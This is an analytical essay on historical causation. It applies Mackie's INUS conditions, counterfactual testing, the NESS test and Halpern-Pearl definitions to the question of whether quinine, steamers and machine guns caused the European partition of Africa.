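Dray's chapter combines these ideas into two tests. The historian must show that the condition was necessary, and she must have some reason to single it out from the other necessary conditions, such as blame, control or surprise. To show necessity, she doesn't need a law that such events never happen without such a cause. Louis XIV might have made himself unpopular in many ways, but the historian who blames his foreign wars claims only that, with everything else as it was, he would not have become so unpopular without them. Dray holds that she reaches this conclusion by judgement, using what else she knows about the reign to imagine it without the wars. This is a fair description of what historians do, but a less reliable guarantee that their conclusions are right, because two historians who know the same archives can judge differently.

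A last distinction, from *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004), is between triggering causes, which come just before an effect and are regularly followed by it, and structuring causes, which make a trigger have the effect it has. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. The distinction fits Africa rather well. Traders and African rulers quarrelled throughout the nineteenth century. In the 1830s a quarrel far up a malarial river could hardly lead to an occupation, since so many of the soldiers would have died. By the 1890s the same sort of quarrel could trigger a protectorate, partly because of structuring causes such as quinine and steamers.

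An enabling factor can therefore be important. The term means only that the factor was already in place when the process began, however much difference it made. A computer's programming, for example, is in place before anyone pushes the mouse, but the cursor will not move without it.

### Necessary conditions, trivial and important

An objector may still say that necessary conditions are too easy to find to be informative. Fire needs oxygen, and a person has to be alive to catch yellow fever, but stating these conditions explains little. "Europeans could not have conquered Africa without the means to do it" may be true in the same uninformative way.

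But oxygen does explain the fire in Hart and Honoré's example of a laboratory designed to exclude it. It doesn't explain a fire in an ordinary house, because all ordinary houses contain oxygen. Dray's chapter makes a similar point about absences. Nobody counts the fact that lightning didn't strike Hitler on 31 August 1939 among the causes of the Second World War, because nobody had any reason to expect that it would.

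Social scientists have tried to measure how trivial or relevant a necessary condition is. Goertz (2006), in *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, credits a comment by Charles Ragin with leading to his basic measure of trivialness. Researchers in this field generally treat a necessary condition as trivial if it is present in every case, whatever the outcome, and as more relevant the more often the outcome occurs when it is present.

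An invented example shows how the two checks work. Suppose we observe 30 African territories in two periods, 1800–34 and 1880–1914, which makes 60 observations. Europeans annex none of the territories in the earlier period and 28 in the later one. Some European power wants 20 of them in the earlier period and all 30 in the later one, and Europeans have modern rifles and medicine only in the later period.

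| Condition | Present | Absent where no annexation occurred | Share of presences with annexation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 60 of 60 | 0 of 32 | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Some power wants the territory | 50 of 60 | 10 of 32 | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Modern rifles and medicine | 30 of 60 | 30 of 32 | 28 of 30 (93%) |

All three conditions are present in all 28 annexations, so all three could be necessary. Oxygen is trivial because it is never absent. Rifles and medicine are far from trivial because they are absent from nearly all the cases without annexation, and annexation nearly always occurs where they are present. Motive is less trivial than oxygen but more trivial than rifles and medicine.

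If the historian looks only at the later period, all three conditions are present in all 30 cases, and annexation occurs in 28 of them. The measures can no longer be used to distinguish rifles from oxygen, because both are present in every case. Whether a condition is trivial therefore depends on the causal field. Someone who objects that capability is trivial has probably assumed a field in which every European power already had it, but that assumption is false over the whole century.

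The table cannot prove that any condition is necessary. Humphreys and Suganami point out that calling A necessary for B means that B never happens without A, in the sample or outside it. A conquest without modern rifles in some other century would refute the general claim that conquest requires them, without changing any number in the table. Most historians can accept this limit because they usually make the narrower claim that Dray describes, about one situation.

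Even an important necessary condition need not be decisive, because the outcome may not follow when the condition is present. If the annexation formula is right, access and some motive were as necessary as capability, so necessity alone gives no reason to rank any of them above the others. A historian who calls capability decisive must also claim that the other conditions were already in place, or would have been anyway, so that gaining the capability was enough to bring about annexation. That may be true of 1880 compared with 1830. It is much less plausible for the 1850s, when Europeans had steamers and quinine and still left most of the interior alone.

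### Where the analysis breaks down

Under Mackie's definition, things that are not causes can count as causes. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, moves one of Mackie's puzzles to Ottoman Istanbul. Soldiers on each side of the Bosphorus assemble when they hear their own horn. The sultan has both horns sounded at the same moment, and the sound does not carry across the water. So whenever the European horn sounds, the soldiers on the Asian side assemble. This rule and the sounding of the European horn are together sufficient for the Asian assembly, but the rule alone is not. The European horn is therefore an INUS condition of the Asian assembly, even though it had no effect on it.

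Many historical conditions can pass Mackie's test without being causes, because they share a cause with the outcome. The industrial metalworking that produced better rifles for European armies also produced bicycles for European cities. Someone could probably find a rule that countries with bicycle factories win colonial wars, and bicycle factories would then pass the test.

Another problem arises even without a regularity. Suppose a set of conditions is sufficient for a British victory, and one of them is that the troops had breech-loaders. That condition can be replaced with two others: that Queen Victoria sneezed that morning, and that *either she did not sneeze or the troops had breech-loaders*. If she did sneeze, both are true, and together they imply that the troops had breech-loaders, so the new set is still sufficient. Without the sneeze it is not, so the sneeze counts as an INUS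 condition of the victory. Strevens shows that this trick works for any event.

The definition also does not distinguish cause from effect. If capability is necessary for annexation, then, as Humphreys and Suganami note, annexation is sufficient for capability, because wherever there was an annexation there must have been capability. This does not mean that annexations produced the rifles.

Strevens repairs Mackie's method by requiring the set of conditions to be causally sufficient. The set must imply the result, and each step in the reasoning must correspond to a real causal process. This rules out the European horn, because its sound never reaches the soldiers on the Asian side, and the sneeze, because no causal process runs from a sneeze through an either-or statement to a rifle. With this requirement, Mackie's method picks out, from everything that had some influence on the event, the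 parts that made a difference to whether it happened.

Mackie hoped that an analysis of conditions would help explain what causation is, but the revised account takes causal processes for granted and leaves their nature to physics. Strevens acknowledges this limitation. It matters more to philosophers than to historians, who rarely doubt causal links such as that between bullets and wounds. In practice, the account requires historians to establish the intermediate steps. A historian who argues that quinine helped cause a conquest has to show that soldiers took it, that fewer of them died, and that expeditions which would otherwise have turned back went on, as well as that quinine came into use before the conquest and that conquest was rare without it.

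Strevens also sketches an extension that lets a historian remove details as well as whole conditions. If a two-kilogram cannonball breaks a jar that any ball between one and ten kilograms would have broken, the explanation should say only that the ball was fairly heavy, because its exact weight made no difference. Likewise, if troops won a battle with Maxim guns but would also have won it with breech-loading rifles, the explanation should mention only that their weapons fired much faster than muskets.

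Strevens restricts the account to deterministic processes, in which a complete set of causes guarantees the result. Wars may not be deterministic, and no historian knows enough to treat them as if they were. A historian who calls capability, access and a motive "sufficient" for annexation can usually mean only that together they made it very likely.

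## Testing by counterfactual: Africa without quinine, steamers or machine guns

If Europeans needed the new technologies to partition Africa, they would not have partitioned it without them. Historians can't test this directly, so they have to infer what would have happened from the historical record. Simensen (1978), in *Counterfactual Arguments in Historical Analysis*, thought the answer was obvious in the case of technology.

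Simensen's article classifies the ways historians use counterfactuals and discusses when they may legitimately do so. His examples come from disputes over the causes of the partition and the effects of colonial rule. Historians need counterfactuals in both. To judge whether colonial rule made Africans poorer, for example, they need some idea of how Africans would have fared without it. Simensen considers technology the clearest example of a necessary cause of European expansion in Africa. He finds an implicit counterfactual, "without technology, never colonization", in Holland Rose's remark that colonisation required "mechanical appliances", and says that such counterfactuals attract little attention because of their "obvious legitimacy".

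The claim that Europeans could never have conquered Africa without their technology is hard to dispute if "technology" includes ships and muskets. But Europeans had both during the four centuries when they mostly stayed on the coast, so this version of the claim explains little about why conquest came around 1880. If "technology" means quinine, steamers and machine guns, the claim is more interesting and much less obvious. Europeans might have managed without one of the three, and "never" rules out even a conquest as late as 1930.

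### Rules for changing the past

The method goes back to a 1905 essay by the German sociologist Max Weber. The historian imagines one or a few of the actual causes changed, and asks whether the same effect "would be expected". She judges this by what Weber called empirical rules, rough generalisations about how people and things behave. A result she would expect under these rules is "objectively possible", which is more than imaginable.

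Weber said little about how to remove a cause when imagining a counterfactual, as Reiss notes in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*. The philosopher David Lewis would remove it by a small miracle, leaving everything before it unchanged. Historians usually ask how it could realistically have been absent. Yuen Foong Khong, for example, asked what would have happened if Britain had stood up to Hitler at Munich in 1938, and he imagined Churchill or another hawk as prime minister instead of Chamberlain. Reiss warns that Churchill would probably also have rearmed Britain faster, so a better outcome might have been due to the extra weapons rather than the firmness.

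A historian might remove the machine gun from the conquest of Africa by imagining a Europe that never industrialised. But that Europe would also lack steamers, cheap rifles and manufacturers in search of markets. If it failed to conquer Africa, nobody could tell whether the lack of machine guns contributed. It is better to suppose that Europe industrialised but its war ministries kept their machine guns at home.

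Weber also wanted the change to be as small as possible, because people's behaviour becomes harder to predict as their circumstances move further from the real ones. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin included a version of this rule in their 1996 list of criteria. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, adapted four of his eight criteria from that list. He separates plausible counterfactuals, such as Archduke Franz Ferdinand surviving his visit to Sarajevo in 1914, from "miracle" ones, such as a world without nuclear weapons. The Archduke could easily have survived, but removing nuclear weapons would require a century of physics and politics to have gone differently. Lebow allows that a small change could alter the date of an invention even where it could not prevent the invention.

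By this standard, quinine is the easiest of the three technologies to remove. Doctors knew in the eighteenth century that cinchona bark helped against fevers, but by the 1820s British doctors had largely given it up. One reason was that Colin Chisholm, a doctor in Grenada, had tried it in the 1790s on a yellow fever epidemic, and the bark does nothing against yellow fever. That mistake could have lasted another forty years with little else in Europe being different. Steamers are the hardest to remove, because by 1840 they depended on no single inventor and any country that could build locomotives could build them.

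Lebow also requires that the change not undermine the rest of the scenario. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads, because people would have had a strong reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would also have been able to build railroads. A related error is to remove a technology while keeping its effects. According to Bolt, steamships cut freight costs enough to make direct trade between Europe and Africa profitable. Without steamships, there would have been fewer merchants who wanted their governments to protect that trade.

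The historian has to spell out each step between the change and the result, partly because a result that depends on many uncertain steps is unlikely. Lebow points out that five steps with a 50 percent chance each have only about a 3 percent chance of all happening. The historian also has to look for substitutes, since people who lack one tool commonly use another. Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, recommends looking for alternatives that existed. He could argue that air forces did not have to switch to metal aircraft in the 1930s, since a few firms went on building good wooden ones, including the de Havilland Mosquito of the Second World War.

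Even a careful counterfactual test gives the wrong result when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. This problem matters most for motives.

### The case against asking

Many historians distrust counterfactuals. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and Richard Evans attacked them at length in *Altered Pasts* (2013). *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki 2024) quotes Evans's complaint that they often "tread on thin evidential ice" and start from carelessly chosen conditions. Evans also objects that they leave out accidents that might have disrupted the imagined course of events.

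The usual reply is that a historian who gives causes is already using counterfactuals. Virmajoki argues that saying quinine helped cause a conquest, and did not merely precede it, implies a claim about what would have happened without quinine. Lebow notes that Carr himself thought Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Virmajoki adds that philosophers have worried too much about choosing the starting change and too little about working out its consequences.

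Nolan, in *The Possibilities of History*, agrees with Evans that long, detailed stories about alternative worlds are marginal to good history, but he thinks historians need to consider short-run alternatives that were feasible. He also shows why an incomplete imagined past can support firm conclusions. If Lincoln had survived in 1865, we could not say who would have been president in 1990, because equally reasonable versions of the story have different presidents that year. But Lincoln would certainly have been president in June 1865, because he is president then in every reasonable version. Similarly, we may be able to say that most of Africa would have been conquered even without the Maxim gun, even if we cannot say who would have taken Uganda.

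A survey by Tetlock and Lebow gives the sceptics some support. They asked some foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts thought the outcome more open when they considered the violent endings. Historians' intuitions about how Africa would have fared without quinine, steamers or machine guns are probably no more consistent.

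The sceptics' objection is strongest for long periods. Too much happened in the seventy years between the spread of quinine and 1914 for anyone to trace an alternative in detail. It is safer to ask how single expeditions and campaigns would have gone without a given technology, and then how many annexations resembled them.

### Prevented, delayed, dearer or smaller

A historian who concludes that events would have gone differently without a technology still has to say how. Europeans might never have conquered the territory, or they might have conquered it later, or at the same time but at greater expense and with more deaths. They might also have conquered less of the continent.

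Historians easily mistake a delay for a prevention. Italy's defeat at Adwa in 1896 delayed its conquest of Ethiopia by forty years. In 1914 the defeat would have looked like a prevention, but Italy invaded again in 1935 and occupied the country from 1936 to 1941. Lebow discusses the opposite case, in which later events undo a change. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada could have conquered England in 1588, but that the English would have driven the Spanish out fairly soon.

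A delay also looks like a smaller conquest if the historian stops counting at a fixed date. Suppose annexations were spread evenly from 1880 to 1914. If each had come ten years later, about 71 percent would still have happened by 1914, and with a delay of twenty years, about 41 percent. Whether the rest would have happened later depends on the First World War and on how long European governments went on wanting colonies, so historians cannot answer that question from the history of quinine.

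In *Malarial Campaigns in Francophone Africa from the 1940s*, Bado calls malaria the main obstacle that "delayed" European expansion. This claim is weaker than Simensen's "never" and easier to defend.

### Without quinine

Curtin (1961), in *The White Man's Grave*, estimates that in the late eighteenth century between 300 and 700 of every 1,000 Europeans newly arrived on the West African coast died within a year. Those who survived the first year then died at a rate of 80 to 120 per thousand. Malaria and yellow fever killed most of them. His later figures show a large improvement:

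| Europeans in West Africa | Period | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Enlisted soldiers | 1819–36 | 483 |
| Army officers | 1819–36 | 209 |
| Royal Navy squadron | 1825–45 | 65 |
| Royal Navy squadron | 1858–67 | 27 |
| Officials, Gold Coast | 1881–97 | 76 |
| Officials, Lagos | 1881–97 | 53 |

Officials lived much better than enlisted soldiers, so quinine should not be credited with the whole difference between their death rates. Officers are a fairer comparison with the officials, and on those figures the death rate fell by 64 to 75 percent.

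The navy's figures cover the same kind of people throughout, and much of the fall in deaths seems to have come before quinine use was routine. The squadron's death rate fell from 58 per thousand in 1840–42 to 27 by 1846–48. The naval doctor Alexander Bryson published his report in favour of regular quinine only in 1847, and the army recommended it to West African governors at the end of 1848, though some naval surgeons had been giving it earlier.

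Other changes can explain part of the fall. British doctors on the coast had been treating fever by drawing twenty to fifty ounces of blood at the start and giving large doses of calomel, a mercury compound. Curtin thinks the two together might have killed a healthy person. Bleeding on this scale became uncommon during the 1830s, and the mercury treatment declined in the 1840s. The navy also learned to anchor at least a mile from shore, restrict boat trips up rivers and sail for a cold climate at the first suspected case of yellow fever. Curtin thinks regular quinine was probably the most important of the decade's medical reforms for Europeans' later health, but says its effects cannot be separated from the general improvement.

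The best-known evidence for quinine comes from expeditions up the river Niger. A private expedition by steamer in 1832–34 lost 83 percent of its Europeans. In 1841 the British government sent another, with chemical filters to clean the air on board, and 35 percent of the Europeans died. Some of the surgeons gave quinine irregularly. One of them, T. R. H. Thomson, kept experimenting and found that a man needed six to ten grains every day. He took it himself and had no fever in Africa, then stopped when he got to England and came down with malaria. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* went farther up the Niger and its tributary the Benue than any Europeans had before. Its commander, William Baikie, followed medical orders Bryson had prepared, and nobody died.

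Luck is an unlikely explanation for the survival of every European on the *Pleiad*, even though there were only about a dozen. If each of twelve men had independently faced the 35 percent risk of death seen in 1841, the chance that all would survive would have been about 0.6 percent. Something had lowered the risk, but the expeditions differed in more than quinine, and Baikie at first gave more credit to his choice of season.

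Bolt's statement that quinine "first made possible" a European presence on the coast is too strong, because European merchants and officials had lived there for centuries despite the death rate. High mortality did affect decisions. In 1830, mainly for medical reasons, the British government decided to withdraw as many Europeans as possible from Sierra Leone and eventually replace them with men of African descent, though it never fully carried this out. Robert Peel's government used the deaths of 1841 as an excuse to recall the Niger expedition, but the British press hardly noticed the loss of 83 percent of a private expedition.

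The French evidence is the most serious challenge to the idea that Europeans needed quinine. Cohen (1983) argues in *Malaria and French Imperialism* that the French used surprisingly little of it even into the twentieth century and kept dying of malaria at high rates, while their empire grew steadily. In one expedition to the French Sudan, roughly present-day Mali, the French died at a rate of 280 per thousand. Their commanders relied more and more on African soldiers, whom they recruited in conquered territories and sent to conquer new ones. Fewer Europeans fought, so fewer died, and once a colony was under control, better housing and communications made it healthier. Cohen concludes that conquest lowered the death rate, rather than a lower death rate making conquest possible.

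If he is right, some of the improvement in Curtin's table resulted from colonisation, since the officials of the 1880s lived in established colonies. In Cohen's figures, the death rate in Algeria fell from 77 per thousand in 1837–47 to 11 in 1892, and the rate in Cochinchina, in southern Vietnam, fell from 115 in 1861 to 29 in 1892. Medicine may also have contributed to these declines, because French army doctors in Algeria had used large doses of quinine since the 1830s.

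African soldiers were a very effective substitute for quinine. According to *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)*, fevers killed 41 percent of British soldiers in Sierra Leone each year between 1816 and 1837, while only 0.2 percent of local African troops died. At those rates, a force of 1,000 Europeans would lose about 410 men in a year, while a force of 100 Europeans and 900 Africans would lose about 43, a reduction of nearly 90 percent without any medicine.

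That is probably too favourable for a long campaign. Curtin explains that Africans acquired their resistance in childhood and that it worked fully only against the local strain of malaria, so soldiers sent far from home had less protection. An army also needs somewhere to recruit, and although the French had held posts in Senegal since long before quinine, Leopold had no such base on the Congo.

Quinine did not protect soldiers very well in the field. According to Margins' summary of *Disease and Empire*, Curtin's later book about European troops, soldiers' death rates fell by nearly 90 percent between 1815 and 1914, but mainly for men in barracks. Soldiers on campaign in the tropics kept dying of disease at rates as high as ever. In 1895 the French invaded Madagascar with about 15,000 soldiers and several thousand drivers and porters. By the usual estimates, about 25 men died in battle and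 close to 6,000 of disease, mostly malaria. France still took the capital that September and annexed the island the following year.

The conquest of Madagascar shows that a government that wanted a territory badly enough could take it despite losses as bad as those of the 1841 Niger expedition, but not that governments would have accepted such losses thirty times over. Without quinine, I expect more people would have died in the conquest of every part of tropical Africa, and conquest would have come later where Europeans had no African army to send. Garrisons, traders and missionaries would have suffered most, because they had to stay. The delay would have been limited, because at the turn of the century Europeans learned that mosquitoes carried malaria and began to use screens and bed nets, which would have given them some protection without the drug. In Egypt and the far south, the absence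 of quinine would have made little difference.

### Without steamers

The two earlier Niger expeditions show that steamers were not enough, since they carried Europeans quickly into the interior, where many or most of them died. But going on foot was no safer. In 1805 the explorer Mungo Park marched overland from the Gambia with about forty Europeans, and disease killed roughly three-quarters of them before they reached the Niger. A steamer could shorten a journey through malarial country, and could take its passengers a long way once they also had quinine.

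Rapids block the lower Congo, so Stanley's porters had to carry his first steamers around them in pieces. Above the rapids, the boats gave Leopold's agents access to thousands of kilometres of waterway. A few hundred Europeans probably could not have claimed the Congo basin so quickly on foot.

Armies marching overland conquered much of Africa. The British took the Sokoto Caliphate largely this way, and the French advance from Senegal depended on marching columns as well as on rivers. In 1868 a British and Indian army of about 13,000 men crossed some 600 kilometres of Ethiopian mountains to rescue hostages from the emperor Tewodros. It won easily and then left, but the expedition cost nearly £9 million. This suggests that a government could send an army almost anywhere overland but would not want to pay for it often.

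Of the overland marches in Ethiopia, Madagascar and Sokoto, the one in Madagascar was the deadliest. The French had planned to bring supplies up a river and then by wagon, and their soldiers had to build a road for the wagons through malarial lowlands. The work killed so many that the commander finally left the wagons behind and sent about 4,000 men ahead with mules. This column took the capital. A better river would probably have saved thousands of lives, but the French conquered the kingdom without one. The three campaigns differed in climate, opponent and much else, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much a river mattered.

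Removing river steamers alone would have made conquest slower and more expensive along the Niger, the Congo and the upper Nile, and might have left parts of the Congo basin unclaimed for some time. It would have changed less in the savannas and the south.

Removing ocean steamers as well would have had wider effects. A sailing fleet could land an army, as a mostly sailing fleet did near Algiers in 1830, but could not reinforce it quickly. After the defeat at Isandlwana in January 1879, steamships brought British reinforcements to Natal in about a month, and the army beat the Zulu that July. The voyage could take two or three months under sail. Britain would probably still have won, but a longer war would have given a reluctant cabinet more time to negotiate a settlement. The loss of cheap freight would also have reduced European trade with Africa, which was one of the reasons for conquest.

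### Without machine guns

Machine guns are the easiest to test, because European powers conquered or claimed large parts of Africa before their armies had the Maxim gun in quantity. The Maxim dates from 1884 and was not available in quantity until around 1890. Britain defeated the Zulu in 1879, France made Tunisia a protectorate in 1881, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. By early 1885 Germany had claimed Togo, Cameroon, Namibia and Tanganyika, and Leopold had his treaties for the Congo. Hand-cranked machine guns such as the Gatling had existed since the 1860s, and the British had a few in Zululand, but they were heavy and often jammed.

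Much of this partition existed only on paper. Germany claimed Tanganyika in 1885 but spent the next two decades fighting for it. The Maxim gun came too late to explain much of the division of the map. It could explain more of the conquest on the ground, because most of the fighting in tropical Africa was still to come and Europeans often had Maxims.

The machine gun was most useful when a large army attacked across open country. In 1893 the British South Africa Company, a private company with a royal charter, invaded the Ndebele kingdom in present-day Zimbabwe. About 700 of its men, with five Maxim guns, beat several thousand Ndebele on the Shangani river and lost very few. At Omdurman in 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than fifty men. Artillery and rifles also did much of the killing, and the army would very likely have won with them alone. The company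 is more likely to have needed its Maxims, because it had little money and would have needed many more men without them.

The machine gun was much less useful against people who refused to fight in the open. Samori Touré, who ruled the Mandinka empire in West Africa, burned crops and withdrew as the French advanced. Bolt says this slowed them very effectively, but it also destroyed the farmland that fed Samori's own people and soldiers. Bolt adds that few African economies could support a full-time guerrilla army for long. European armies won such wars partly because they could get food and money from elsewhere. The long wars against the Igbo and in the forests of Ivory Coast also continued well into the period when European armies had Maxim guns.

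A European force without the Maxim gun would still have had breech-loading rifles, light artillery and African allies. Historians who credit the Maxim with these conquests often overlook these substitutes. Without machine guns, Europeans would most likely have needed larger forces and lost more men, and some private companies might have failed or waited for a government to help them. There is little reason to think that most of the continent would have escaped conquest.

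### Without all three

The three technologies together could have been important even though Europeans could probably have managed without any one of them, because each made up for the lack of another. With quinine, an army could survive a slow march, and with a steamer it could leave malarial country sooner.

A hypothetical campaign shows how the losses multiply. With all three technologies, it takes 400 Europeans half a year, and disease kills them at a yearly rate of 50 per thousand. Without machine guns the campaign needs twice as many men, without steamers it takes twice as long, and without quinine the death rate is five times as high.

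| Technology removed | Men | Years | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Machine guns | 800 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 |
| Steamers | 400 | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Quinine | 400 | 0.5 | 250 | 50 |
| All three | 800 | 1 | 250 | 200 |

The three separate removals add 10, 10 and 40 deaths, which would bring the total to 70 if the effects simply added up. Removing all three together gives 200. A government that would tolerate 50 deaths for a colony might well refuse 200. But if nine-tenths of the men were African soldiers with strong resistance to local malaria, European deaths would fall back to about 20, so even this combination had a partial substitute.

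No small change to the past would remove quinine, steamers and machine guns all at once, so this counterfactual is close to what Lebow calls a miracle. The closest real case is tropical Africa before about 1840, when Europeans held forts, islands and a few river valleys. The Portuguese had been using African soldiers in Angola for more than two centuries and still did not control most of it. This suggests that the partition would have been much smaller without all three. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of losing them, because Europeans before 1840 also lacked breech-loading rifles and some of the motives of the 1880s.

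My best guess is that, without the three technologies, Europeans would still have taken most of northern and southern Africa by 1914, along with a wider strip of the tropical coast, but would have left much of the tropical interior unconquered. I am fairly confident about the north and south but much less so about the interior, where African troops under European officers might have conquered much of it with breech-loaders. If Europeans had lacked those rifles too, they would have had only muskets, which Africans also had in large numbers, and conquest of the interior by 1914 would have been very unlikely. Simensen's "never" is a stronger claim, because it requires that Europeans never acquired better weapons and medicine, or lost interest in Africa before they did.

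## Handling several motives that would each have sufficed

Suppose a government annexes a territory for its trade, its position on a sea route and the prestige of holding it, and any one of these motives would have been enough. If one motive had been absent, the government would still have annexed the territory for the other two. By the counterfactual test, then, none of the three motives was a cause, although the government clearly acted for some reason. Capability does pass the test, because the government could not have annexed the territory without the means of conquest.

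A historian who applied this test across the continent could wrongly conclude that technology caused the partition and that motives hardly mattered. The mistake is easy to miss because each step in the reasoning looks sound.

### Three ways for causes to combine

An outcome is overdetermined when it has two or more causes and each would have sufficed alone. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of several arsonists who drop matches when one match is enough to start the fire. Removing any one arsonist would not have prevented the fire, but each helped to cause it.

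In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) repeats a lawyer's example in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. The shot fails the counterfactual test, as an arsonist's match does, because Victoria would have died without it, but here only one of the two acts killed her.

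Joint causes are sufficient only in combination. If a forest is so damp that it burns only when lightning strikes and someone also drops a match, both events are necessary for the fire, and the counterfactual test correctly identifies both as causes.

Historians often can't tell from a list of motives how each contributed to the decision. If a file mentions trade, strategy and prestige, each motive might have been enough on its own, one might have settled the matter before anyone considered the others, or the cabinet might have needed all three before it would agree to the expense.

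### The NESS test

Courts have long faced this problem. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If two people separately start fires that are each big enough to burn down a house, each can truthfully say the house would have burned down anyway.

Hart and Honoré proposed a better test, which the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed from 1985 onward. Under Wright's version, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS for short. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) sets it out as a procedure, which comes to three steps:

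1. List the conditions that were actually present.
2. Choose from them a set that includes the suspected cause and is sufficient for the outcome.
3. Take the suspected cause out of the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer sufficient, it was a cause.

The earlier annexation formula, with access left out and prestige in place of rivalry, shows how this works:

annexation if and only if capability and (trade or strategy or prestige)

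Suppose capability, trade, strategy and prestige were all present. To test trade, the historian chooses the set *capability and trade*, which is sufficient for annexation. Capability alone is not sufficient, so trade was a cause. The other two motives do not affect this result because they are not in the set. By the same reasoning, strategy, prestige and capability were causes too.

The test still excludes some factors. If nobody cared about prestige, it was not an actual condition and cannot be in the set. If a minister had a cold that day, the test excludes the cold because any set that is sufficient with it is also sufficient without it.

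The NESS test closely resembles Mackie's account of INUS conditions, but it drops his requirement that no other complete set of conditions be present. In a later book, Mackie held that anything we call a cause must have been necessary in the circumstances. Ennis tries to refute this claim in *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*.

*Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) calls Wright's work the most successful and influential in its area. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they know of it. The test's main weakness is the word "sufficient". Drinking a lethal dose of poison looks sufficient for the victim's death, so the poison seems to pass the test even though the shot killed her. To exclude the poison, we have to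 count a set of conditions as sufficient only if the process it starts runs to its end. This closely resembles Strevens's requirement that each step correspond to a real causal process.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed another repair in 2001. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes theirs as still the most influential account of what caused a particular event. They represent a situation by variables, such as whether a government had a trade motive, and by equations that state how each variable depends on others. They then apply the counterfactual test under altered circumstances. For a factor to be a cause, three conditions must hold:

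1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. In some permitted version of the circumstances, changing the factor prevents the outcome.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The 2001 definition and its 2005 revision allow a historian to switch other factors off. To test trade in the annexation model, she switches off strategy and prestige. The government then annexes the territory if it has the trade motive and not otherwise. The definitions also require, roughly, that with the suspected cause in place, the outcome still happens in the altered circumstances, even if other factors return to their actual values. Trade meets this requirement too, so it was a cause.

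*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives a stricter definition. The historian may hold other factors at their actual values but may not change them. Strategy and prestige were present, so she cannot remove them when she tests trade alone, and the annexation still happens without trade. Removing all three motives prevents the annexation, but removing only two does not, so the three together make up one cause and each is part of it.

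| Test | Capability | One motive | All three motives together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Each already counts |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause | Each already counts |
| Halpern, 2015 | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

The dispute over definitions is not settled. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) counts seven definitions proposed by two philosophers, Andreas and Günther, between them. The choice matters little for the annexation model, because all the repaired tests agree that each motive contributed and differ only over whether to call it a cause or part of one. The 2015 version is useful because it distinguishes motives that were each enough from motives that were needed together.

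### How grouping makes technology look primary

In this model capability passes the simple test and every single motive fails it. But the model has one entry for all the means of conquest and three for the reasons. A historian could just as well split the means and merge the reasons:

annexation if and only if (breech-loading rifles or Maxim guns) and some motive

If an army has both weapons, neither passes the simple test, because the army would have won the war with the other. Without a motive there is no war, so the wish for territory now looks like the indispensable cause and the weapons look interchangeable. Yet both formulas could describe the same war.

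The evidence suggests that Europeans could probably have conquered most of Africa if they had lacked any one of quinine, steamers and machine guns, but would have struggled to take the tropical interior if they had lacked all three. If the motives were replaceable in the same way, then the Maxim gun has the same causal standing as the desire for markets, and capability as a whole has the same standing as motives as a whole. Someone who says that technology was necessary but the desire for markets was not is comparing a whole class of causes with one member of another class.

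Industrialisation contributed to manufacturers' search for markets as well as to steamers and cheap rifles, so grouping causes by common origin would put some motives together with capability. This weakens the argument that capability is a single factor because steamers and cheap rifles share an origin, while a missionary's hopes and a minister's fears for the Suez Canal have no comparable one.

What the model includes matters even more than the grouping. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, as with Mackie's causal field, nothing in the background can count as a cause. Halpern observes that disagreements about causes often stem from disagreements about the model. The dispute between historians of technology and historians of diplomacy seems to be partly of this kind.

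### Were the motives each sufficient?

So far we have assumed that each of the three motives was sufficient. Historians sometimes make the same assumption without noticing, and call the partition "overdetermined" because they have found many reasons for it. Finding many reasons doesn't show that any one of them would have been enough on its own.

A hypothetical cabinet of nine needs five votes to send an expedition. Three ministers vote for it because of trade, two because of strategy and two because of prestige, so the proposal passes by seven votes to two. None of the motives was sufficient on its own. Trade was necessary, because only four ministers would have voted in favour without it. Strategy and prestige were each unnecessary, because the proposal would still have had five votes if either had been absent. All three motives pass the NESS test, because trade and strategy together supply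 exactly five votes, as do trade and prestige. A historian who said only that the decision was overdetermined would miss that it could not have passed without trade.

Foeken describes at least three motives for Bismarck's turn to colonies in 1884. An anti-British colonial policy might win nationalist votes in the election that October. It would also bring Germany closer to France and so help keep France away from Russia. And German merchants feared that Britain and France would shut them out of West Africa, though the convention that alarmed them covered only the coast from Senegal to Sierra Leone and never came into force.

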